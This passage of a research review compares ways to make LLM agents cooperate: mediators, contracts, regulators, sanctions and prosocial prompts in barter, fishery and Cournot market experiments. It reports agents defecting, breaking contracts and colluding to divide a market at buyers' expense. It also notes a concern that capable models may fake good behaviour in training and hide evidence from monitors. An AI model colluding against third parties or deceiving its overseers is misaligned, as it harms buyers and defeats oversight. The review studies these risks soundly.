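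Agents bartered with seven to nine neighbours over 200 rounds. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or defect by taking the goods and delivering nothing. The prompts told agents to care only about their own gains. In every condition, agents could send messages and see how often each partner had defected on past trades.

The researchers added hostile agents programmed to defect on every trade. There were 4 from round 51, 8 from round 101 and 16 from round 151, when they made up almost half the market. The score is each round's average gain per honest agent, summed over the rounds.

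| Condition | Added rule | Rounds 1–50, no hostile agents | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | If both sides delegate, the mediator carries out the trade | 359 | 1,556 |
| Changing partners | Agents can cut links to neighbours and ask for new ones | 339 | 1,352 |
| Central regulator | A program warns, fines and suspends offenders | 318 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | None | 318 | 1,209 |
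| Contracts | A party that breaks a signed deal pays the other 6 | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | A program publishes a trust score for each agent | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | An agent pays 1 to accuse another, which pays 5 if found guilty | 206 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent gives up 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 685 |

Agents scored 29% higher with mediation than with communication alone. With mediation, their score rose from 359 in the first 50 rounds to 407 in the last 50, while with communication alone it fell from 318 to 283. Agents sent 57.8% of their trades through the mediator, and none defected on the rest. Ng and Shen think the option to delegate deterred defection even in trades that did not use it. The prompt may also have helped, since it described delegation as the "strongest tool against defection" and recommended using it with partners who had a bad record.

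The central regulator, adapted from the governance graph in the Cournot experiment, did slightly better than communication alone. It also led to much more equal gains than mediation, the only other mechanism for which Ng and Shen discuss inequality. The market's Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gains the same, was 0.068 with the regulator and 0.221 with mediation.

Second-order free-riding, which Ng and Shen blame for the poor result of costly sanctions, can't be the main reason for it. If nobody punished, the market would work as it does with communication alone and score about 1,209, not 685. Before any hostile agent arrived, the gap was already about 2.6 points per agent per round. Each point spent on a sanction destroys 4 points in total, so agents spending an average of about 0.65 points per round on punishing each other would account for that gap. It therefore seems more likely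 that agents punished too much or punished the wrong agents, unless the new rule led them to trade less. The same objection applies to complaints, which Ng and Shen say agents rarely used.

### Hostile agents and single runs

Ng and Shen then tested mediation against hostile agents tuned to do as much damage as possible. The most damaging version of these agents lowered the honest agents' score by 13.3%, from 1,556 to 1,350. The market kept working, and honest agents still gained from trade in every round. Ng and Shen didn't test other mechanisms against the tuned agents, so the results don't show that mediation withstands them better than, for example, a regulator would.

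The size of the loss is also uncertain. Another version of the hostile agents raised the honest agents' score by 14.0%. Ng and Shen attribute this to the extra trading opportunities the newcomers brought, but it could be chance, because they ran each condition only once. If chance can move the score that much, the 13.3% loss might be noise, and so might the 7% gap between contracts and communication alone. Mediation's 29% lead and the 43% shortfall of costly sanctions are less likely to be noise, but all the results come from a single model.

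### Why contracts lead in one study and trail in the other

Contracts have much more room to improve results in CoopEval than in the marketplace. In CoopEval, players meet once and defect almost every time unless something stops them, so a good contract can add nearly the whole gain from cooperation. In the marketplace, agents deal with the same neighbours for 200 rounds and can see who has cheated, so even the condition with communication alone includes repetition and reputation. Honest agents in that condition gained 6.4 points per round before any hostile agents arrived, which left less for contracts to improve.

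The contracts also differ in how they set penalties. In CoopEval, the players choose how much each action requires a player to pay, and the program transfers the money automatically. They can set the payment high enough to make cooperation the dominant strategy. In the marketplace, the penalty is always 6, however large the trade. An agent that receives its partner's goods but holds back the three units it owes may be able to swap those units elsewhere for goods worth 9, which leaves it 3 ahead after the penalty. A penalty that grew with the size of the trade would prevent this.

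Agents broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due, or 21.3%. Some of these breaches may not have been deliberate. Stocks shrink by a fifth each round, and what remains is rounded down to whole units, so an agent that carries over a single unit loses it and may be unable to deliver.

Signing also takes more effort in the marketplace, where agents need a new contract for each trade they want to protect, whereas a CoopEval contract covers the whole game. Agents rejected 723 of the 4,817 proposed contracts and let another 725 expire unanswered. They completed 2,717 trades in total, compared with 8,330 under mediation and 12,563 with communication alone. Mediation took less effort because agents voted on the mediator's rules once, at the start, and could then delegate a trade in one step.

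Ng and Shen treat the low number of trades as a main cause of the poor result, but agents can trade less without earning much less. Agents with contracts made about a fifth as many trades as those with communication alone and still earned 93% as much, so their average trade must have been larger or more profitable. Agents with a mediator also traded less often than those with communication alone, and they earned more.

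The consequences of refusing a contract also differ between the two studies. In CoopEval, a player who refuses to sign usually ends up in mutual defection. A marketplace agent can trade without a contract, and an honest agent with a reliable partner gains little from a penalty that neither would incur. Neither study tried a standing contract that covered every trade between two neighbours, with a penalty in proportion to the goods owed. Such a contract would remove most of these differences.

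### Tests with newer models

Newer models have since overtaken all those in CoopEval, as well as DeepSeek-V3. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, most of them more recent, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. All except GPT-4o still defected in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so a mechanism is still needed. The paper did not repeat the tests of contracts and mediators.

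Kundu and colleagues studied a different mechanism, which tells two players how similar their decisions tend to be. A player who expects the other to make the same choice may conclude that cooperating leads to mutual cooperation. With similarity scores from tests of moral judgment and personality, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gain (0.72). Kundu and colleagues rank this just above mediation, but their result comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, while mediation's 0.695 is an average over four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mediation scored 0.83 and repetition 0.77, so similarity would rank below both. Gemini and Claude also cooperated when the similarity score came from random coin tosses, which shows that they can trust a meaningless score.

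*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies agents that negotiate their own contracts in either formal or everyday language. Across a range of models, agents did poorly when the parties were in unequal positions. The models in CoopEval also did poorly in the trust game, the only one of its four dilemmas that gives players different roles.

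## Changing the game compared with changing the agents' values

The mechanisms described so far are meant to work on agents that care only about their own payoff. The alternative is to make agents care about each other, so that they cooperate without a contract, a fine or a mediator. Which approach is better depends partly on who controls the agents and partly on how much a mechanism can observe.

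### Ways to change an agent

The quickest way to change an agent's values is a prompt, such as the prosocial instructions that Phelps and Russell (2025) studied. Training goes deeper because it alters the weights that determine how a model behaves. Tennant and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models toward moral decisions, and Piche and colleagues (2025) worked on training them in robust social strategies. Another idea is to find the pattern of internal activity that represents concern for others and amplify it while the model runs. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) lists methods that predate language-model agents, such as giving agents an aversion to inequality or placing fixed prosocial agents among them.

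Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, express concern for others as a single number, λ. Their agent maximises

own payoff + λ × welfare.

A selfish agent has a λ of 0, and an agent with a very high λ cares almost only about total welfare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 point and raises welfare by 1, an agent cooperates if its λ is above 1. Because welfare includes the agent's own payoff, a λ above 1 means valuing the other player's points at more than half of one's own, which is the same threshold as before.

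Huang and colleagues estimated λ, or how much models care by default, from their choices in simple dilemmas with no contract and no instruction about goals. They assumed that a model usually, but not always, picks the action that best serves its goal. The estimate was about 4 or more for GPT-4o, and 0.11 or less for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast.

GPT-4o is the only one of the five models that does not reason before it answers. This fits a finding by Li and Shirado (2025), which Tewolde cites, that models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas. But GPT-4o is also the oldest, and the recent models in CoopEval defected with or without reasoning, so something else in newer training may matter more than reasoning.

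Prompts had a much larger effect than these defaults. In a version of the GovSim fishery, Huang and colleagues told five agents to maximise either their own catch or the group's. Switching all five to the group's catch raised the total by about 120 tons on average and made the stock last about four months longer. (If the fish double every month, a group can sustainably catch 600 tons in a year.)

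### Three premises for leaving values alone

Tewolde argues for mechanisms on the premise that no designer controls every agent's values. On an open platform, agents may not all have received the same moral instruction, and those told to accept a lower payoff may stop doing so under strong pressure to optimise.

However, the language-model agents in the experiments above all run on models from a small number of companies. If those companies trained their models to cooperate, the training would affect agents on many platforms at once, whereas a mediator works only where somebody has set one up. The research agenda in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* takes this approach, proposing to find out which properties of agents lead to good outcomes so that developers and regulators can aim for them.

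But operators can undo a default, so a platform that relies on good defaults depends on every operator leaving them in place. In one of Huang and colleagues' games, two agents agreed to cooperate but nothing enforced the agreement. Models with no instruction about their goals reached the best joint outcome in 88.7% of plays. When the prompt told them to maximise their own payoff, the figure fell to 10.4%. The researchers had not trained these models to cooperate, so a trained disposition might hold up better.

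The second premise is that selfish agents exploit unconditional cooperators and eventually replace them. Suppose two owners each deploy either a selfish agent or a caring one that always cooperates, and the agents then play the Prisoner's Dilemma. The owners face the same dilemma when they choose which agent to deploy.

Selection also favors selfish agents. If a share x of the population is caring and agents meet at random, a caring agent earns 2x on average and a selfish one earns 3x + (1 − x), or 1 + 2x, so selfish agents are always 1 point ahead. Under the selection rule from CoopEval, a population that started out 90% caring would be only about 6% caring after 50 steps. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can cause a collapse, and that it gains more than the others if no one else is exploiting them.

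But an agent can care about others without cooperating unconditionally. Suppose caring agents recognise each other and defect on everyone else. They earn 2 from each other and 1 from selfish agents, so they average 1 + x, where x is the share of caring agents. Selfish agents always earn 1, so the share of caring agents grows from any starting level. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could check each other's source code for prosocial goals before they start to work together. Someone would have to prove that agents run the code they show, so protecting good values this way also requires an institution.

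The third premise is that a mechanism can make cooperation the best choice for a selfish agent. In a companion paper to their Cournot experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, with Pierucci as first author, base their argument on this premise. As with the fines discussed earlier, the sanction only has to exceed what an agent gains by departing from the best joint plan.

This requires the institution to tell whether an agent has departed or complied. If it can't, it has to treat both cases the same way, and the agent gains by departing no matter how large the sanction is. Huang and colleagues base their main counter-argument on this problem.

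### Contracts that cannot name every action

An incomplete contract treats some situations alike even though the parties ought to act differently in them. Huang and colleagues collect several reasons economists have given for why contracts stay incomplete. A party may know that the other cheated but be unable to prove it. Some events are too unlikely to justify the cost of writing a clause, and others are too complex to describe. Parties may also leave a term vague on purpose, or find that enforcing a term would cost too much.

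Suppose two firms send AI agents to build software together. Each agent can contribute code or contribute nothing, and can work with high or low effort. The platform sees whether code arrives but not how carefully the agent tested it. The payoffs below apply Huang and colleagues' formula for hidden effort to the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, multiplied by 12 to avoid fractions. Without a contract, both agents defect and end with 10 each. The table shows what happens when a contract makes both contribute:

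| | Agent 2 makes high effort | Agent 2 makes low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 makes high effort** | 22, 22 | 19, 24 |
| **Agent 1 makes low effort** | 24, 19 | 18, 18 |

The highest total is 44, when both agents work hard. But an agent whose partner works hard gets 24 by slacking and only 22 by working hard. If the partner slacks, the agent gets 19 by working hard and 18 by slacking. The game is now a version of Chicken. In its two equilibria without randomising, one agent works hard and the other slacks, for a total of 43. In a third equilibrium, each works hard with probability one third, for an expected total of 40.

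No fine can raise the total to 44, because in all four cells the platform sees only that both agents delivered code. Still, the contract raises the total from 20 to at least 40, leaving it only 1 to 4 points short of 44 because effort is hidden.

Agents that care enough about each other can get those points too. When the partner works hard, an agent that switches from low to high effort loses 2 points and raises the total by 1. It therefore prefers high effort if λ is above 2, which means valuing the partner's points at more than two thirds of its own. Two such agents could sustain the best outcome without the contract, because they would also contribute code, which requires only a λ above 1.

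### What the theorem assumes

Huang and colleagues state the general result in terms of possible states of the world. A contract can't distinguish every state, so it sorts them into groups and applies one rule to each group. They call a group incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in all of its states. The cooperation gap of a mechanism is the expected value of

highest possible welfare − welfare in the best equilibrium among selfish agents.

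By the theorem, this gap is positive for every mechanism available to the designer if, under each one, there is some chance of a state in which no welfare-maximising outcome is a Nash equilibrium. With a finite number of states, the gap is at least p × γ, where p is the probability of the least likely state and γ is the smallest loss of welfare from any outcome that falls short of the best. The software example has only one state, so p is 1. The second-highest total is 43, one below the highest, so γ is also 1. The gap is therefore at least 1, which is the loss in the better equilibria.

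If no best outcome is an equilibrium, the best equilibrium must fall short of the best outcome, so the important question is when that assumption holds. Huang and colleagues prove that either of two conditions is sufficient in dilemmas where defecting is dominant. The first is that the evidence looks the same whether or not some agent has defected from the best outcome. The second is that the largest incentive the mechanism can offer is smaller than the temptation to defect.

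A missing clause does not by itself make an agent choose badly. Suppose a delivery agent should take the bridge in dry weather and the tunnel in a storm, but the contract cannot include terms about the weather. If the contract pays for arriving on time, an agent that sees the weather will still pick the right route. In the software example, a contract could likewise pay for the quality of the result if the platform could measure it.

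Huang and colleagues discuss a more general objection from economists. Maskin and Tirole argued in 1999 that, under certain conditions, parties can write a good contract without describing future events, as long as they can forecast the possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate. Others replied that this is too demanding for real parties, whose reasoning is limited and whose dealings are complex. It may be easier for software than for people to keep a commitment not to renegotiate, but such a commitment can also lock in a bad rule.

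In the preprint of May 2026, Huang and colleagues claim that no "realistic" mechanism can remove the loss, while the abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* on the ICML website uses "common" instead of "realistic". Under either wording, a mechanism that observes more or can impose larger penalties might still remove the loss.

The proof that prosocial agents close the gap assumes that the agents know which actions are best in their current state. Caring about others therefore helps when the agents know something that the contract can't use. If nobody knows the state, prosocial agents have to guess too.

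Huang and colleagues also prove that in a strict dilemma, every agent earns more when all cooperate fully than in any selfish equilibrium of the base game. This guarantee does not extend to a game that already has a contract. In the software example, the agent that slacks under the contract earns 24 but would earn 22 if both agents became prosocial, so its owner would have a reason to object.

### Experiments that combine contracts and prosocial prompts

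To test the argument, Huang and colleagues turned the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt into business scenarios with a table of payoffs. In one, two AI companies decide whether to enforce safeguards against fraud, and outsiders can't see how much effort goes into the safeguards. Pairs of identical models negotiated a contract for up to five turns. For enforced contracts, a separate coding model turned the agreement into a program that could fine agents, transfer points or override an agent's choice. The program could not detect or change the agents' effort.

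The researchers combined three kinds of contract with three kinds of prompt. For the Prisoner's Dilemma with hidden effort, the table shows the share of plays in which both agents cooperated with high effort, averaged over five models.

| | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish prompt | 0.0% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| No instruction about goals | 9.2% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
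| Prosocial prompt | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

With enforced contracts, prosocial agents were about 60 percentage points ahead of selfish ones. When the game did not involve effort, the difference fell to 16 points and was not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues conclude that contracts and prosocial values are substitutes when a contract can cover everything that matters, and complements when it cannot.

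The agents in the prosocial row reached the best outcome almost every time without a contract, so adding one made no difference. Calling the two "complements" is less accurate here than saying that prosocial values made the contract unnecessary, even with hidden effort.

The middle row shows more clearly how contracts and values support each other. An unenforced contract added about 80 points for models with no instruction about goals but only 10 for selfish ones, and enforcing it added nothing more for the models with no instruction. Most of those models chose high effort even though the agreements couldn't mention effort. The prompt's wording may be part of the reason, since the published example includes the instruction "Honor your commitment and follow the agreed terms", which is itself an intervention on values.

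The middle row also weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Huang and colleagues argue that the four models with a λ near zero need explicit prosocial intervention to recover the lost welfare. But those four, which were selfish without an agreement, reached the best outcome in 80% to 96% of plays when they had an enforced contract and no instruction about goals.

The success of the prosocial prompt is less informative than it looks, because the prompt gave the models the same goal that the researchers used to score them. The models could also see the payoffs, so each one only had to find the highest total in the table and assume that the other copy of itself would do the same.

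The percentages also make selfish agents' losses look larger than they were, because they count only plays that reached the exact optimum. An outcome worth 43 out of 44 counts as a failure. Measured in points, selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63% as much as prosocial agents without contracts in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 87% as much in the stag hunt. Hidden effort doesn't account for all of the remaining loss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish agents under an enforced contract cooperated only 82% of the time, and a better contract could have prevented most of the defections.

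Incompleteness explains even less of the fishery results. When the fish doubled every month, a one-line rule that nobody takes more than 10 tons would have been nearly perfect. Yet enforced contracts lowered the total catch by about 28 tons compared with no contract, while unenforced ones raised it by about 32. The agents often set limits far too low. One GPT-4o group allowed each agent only 1.5 tons a month until the stock recovered to 75 tons. Groups also rarely corrected such rules, renegotiating in only 12.2% of the rounds in which the rule in force was inefficient.

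When the growth rate varied at random between 1.5 and 2.5, unenforced contracts still raised the catch by about 30 tons. Enforced ones lowered it by about 5 tons, which is within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues say that contracts degrade in the unpredictable fishery, but these averages don't show it. Prosocial prompts helped in both versions.

In a smaller test, the researchers gave Grok 4.1 Fast a fixed agreement and varied only whether the prompt said it would be enforced. In the simple games, violations fell from 27.3% to 4.0% when the model expected enforcement. In the fishery, where the agents had selfish prompts and a limit of 3 tons, they fell from 84.7% to 51.3%. The limit was well below the sustainable catch of 10 tons, so many of those violations may have harmed nobody.

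### Why prompts worked here and failed in the Cournot market

The Cournot experiment gave the opposite ranking. A prompt that banned collusion made almost no difference on average, while the governance graph reduced collusion considerably. One explanation is that the Cournot firms were still instructed to maximise profit, which conflicted with the ban, whereas the prosocial prompt replaced the selfish goal altogether.

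A business is unlikely to accept that replacement, because an agent that maximises the group's catch would let a rival take all the fish if the total stayed the same. A moderate λ would be easier to accept, and the software example shows how to calculate the minimum. However, Huang and colleagues tested only the two extremes and the models' defaults, so it is unclear whether a prompt can produce a stable value in between.

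Mechanisms may also have effects that outlast them. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018), a planning agent learned to promote cooperation among other learning agents. In some games, cooperation remained stable after the researchers switched the planner off. This makes sense in a stag hunt, where hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium and the agents only need to reach it. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish agents would have a reason to defect again as soon as the incentives stopped.

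### Positions on what researchers should build

The position papers are less opposed than their titles suggest. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues) argues for the institutional side, but two of its authors, Huang and Truong, also worked on the argument for prosocial agents. The paper, presented at an ICML workshop, proposes that safety researchers test the "model-in-institution", because individually aligned models can still produce harmful outcomes together.

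Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues focus on sanctions but deny that agent societies simply need more punishment. They argue that a sanction also depends on institutions that make it understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible. The experiments above support at least the need for it to be understandable, since the Qwen agents that punished generous contributors could punish but had no shared understanding of what punishment was for. The proposed tests would vary the models, the shared resource, the makeup of the group, the type of enforcement and the ways to repair cooperation after a breach.

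Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues go further in their companion paper, which uses Crawford and Ostrom's grammar of institutions. In this grammar, a norm states who must do what and under which conditions, and a rule adds an "or else", the sanction for breaking it. Training and prompts give an agent norms, which it may override when they conflict with its goals. The governance graph turns those norms into rules. People also obey out of moral commitment, emotion or concern for their reputation, but the researchers think AI may lack reliable counterparts to these motives. They therefore want institutions to work through formal sanctions alone, though they describe their framework as a complement to training on human feedback.

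This assumption seems too pessimistic about current models, which mostly kept agreements that nobody enforced (middle row of the table above). It is more reasonable for agents whose operators have told them to be selfish. The paper's other concern, that capable models may deceive their overseers, is also a problem for institutions, because an agent that can fake good behaviour during training may also learn to hide evidence from a monitor.

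In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) criticise how developers build AI. They call an approach solipsistic if it treats the world as something that doesn't react to the AI. Developers train a model on fixed data and score it on fixed tests, but people, organisations and other AI systems adapt to it once it is in use. In one of their scenarios, reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings for their users, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, even though every system does its job well.

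Trivedi and colleagues treat cooperation as the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and keeps revising them, so neither a set of values nor a one-time rule can provide it. They call for tests against opponents that adapt, for institutions as a basic part of the design, and for preserving people's skills and their freedom to make decisions. They also argue that competition alone will not produce cooperation. Agents need to meet identifiable partners repeatedly, with reputation and punishment, and selection has to act before too much damage is done. But AI agents often deal with each other anonymously, and their owners can retrain or redeploy them through shells that hide who is responsible.

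Their argument also applies to mechanisms. The monitor in the Cournot experiment uses fixed thresholds, and firms that worked them out could keep their specialisation just below the limit, so an institution would need to revise the thresholds as the firms learned. The stronger claim, that highly capable systems built in the usual way are unlikely to cooperate, rests on argument rather than experiment. The models in CoopEval came from ordinary training and still wrote and signed workable contracts, although none of their opponents were learning to exploit them.

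### Whose welfare a prosocial agent should value

Huang and colleagues define a prosocial agent as one that cares only about the players' total payoff. Two Cournot firms with that goal would divide the market at the buyers' expense. Making the firms prosocial would thus create a cartel without an agreement that a regulator could find.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) take up this problem at the level of organisations. An AI system that perfectly serves a company can still do harm if the company's goals conflict with other people's interests. They therefore want to simultaneously align AI systems and institutions with what people value. They also doubt that a payoff number can represent those values, because it doesn't distinguish what people care about from an impulse or an addiction. For example, a user's wish for connection becomes an engagement figure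 for the platform and then revenue for its investors. They propose richer models of value, which they describe as still mostly theoretical.

In the Cournot market, even a simple numerical objective would be an improvement if it included the buyers' gains. Firms and buyers together gain 5,400 when the firms divide the market, compared with about 5,578 in the ordinary equilibrium, so an agent that counted everyone's gains equally would not choose to divide it. But the firms write their agents' prompts, and they would earn less if their agents stopped dividing the market.
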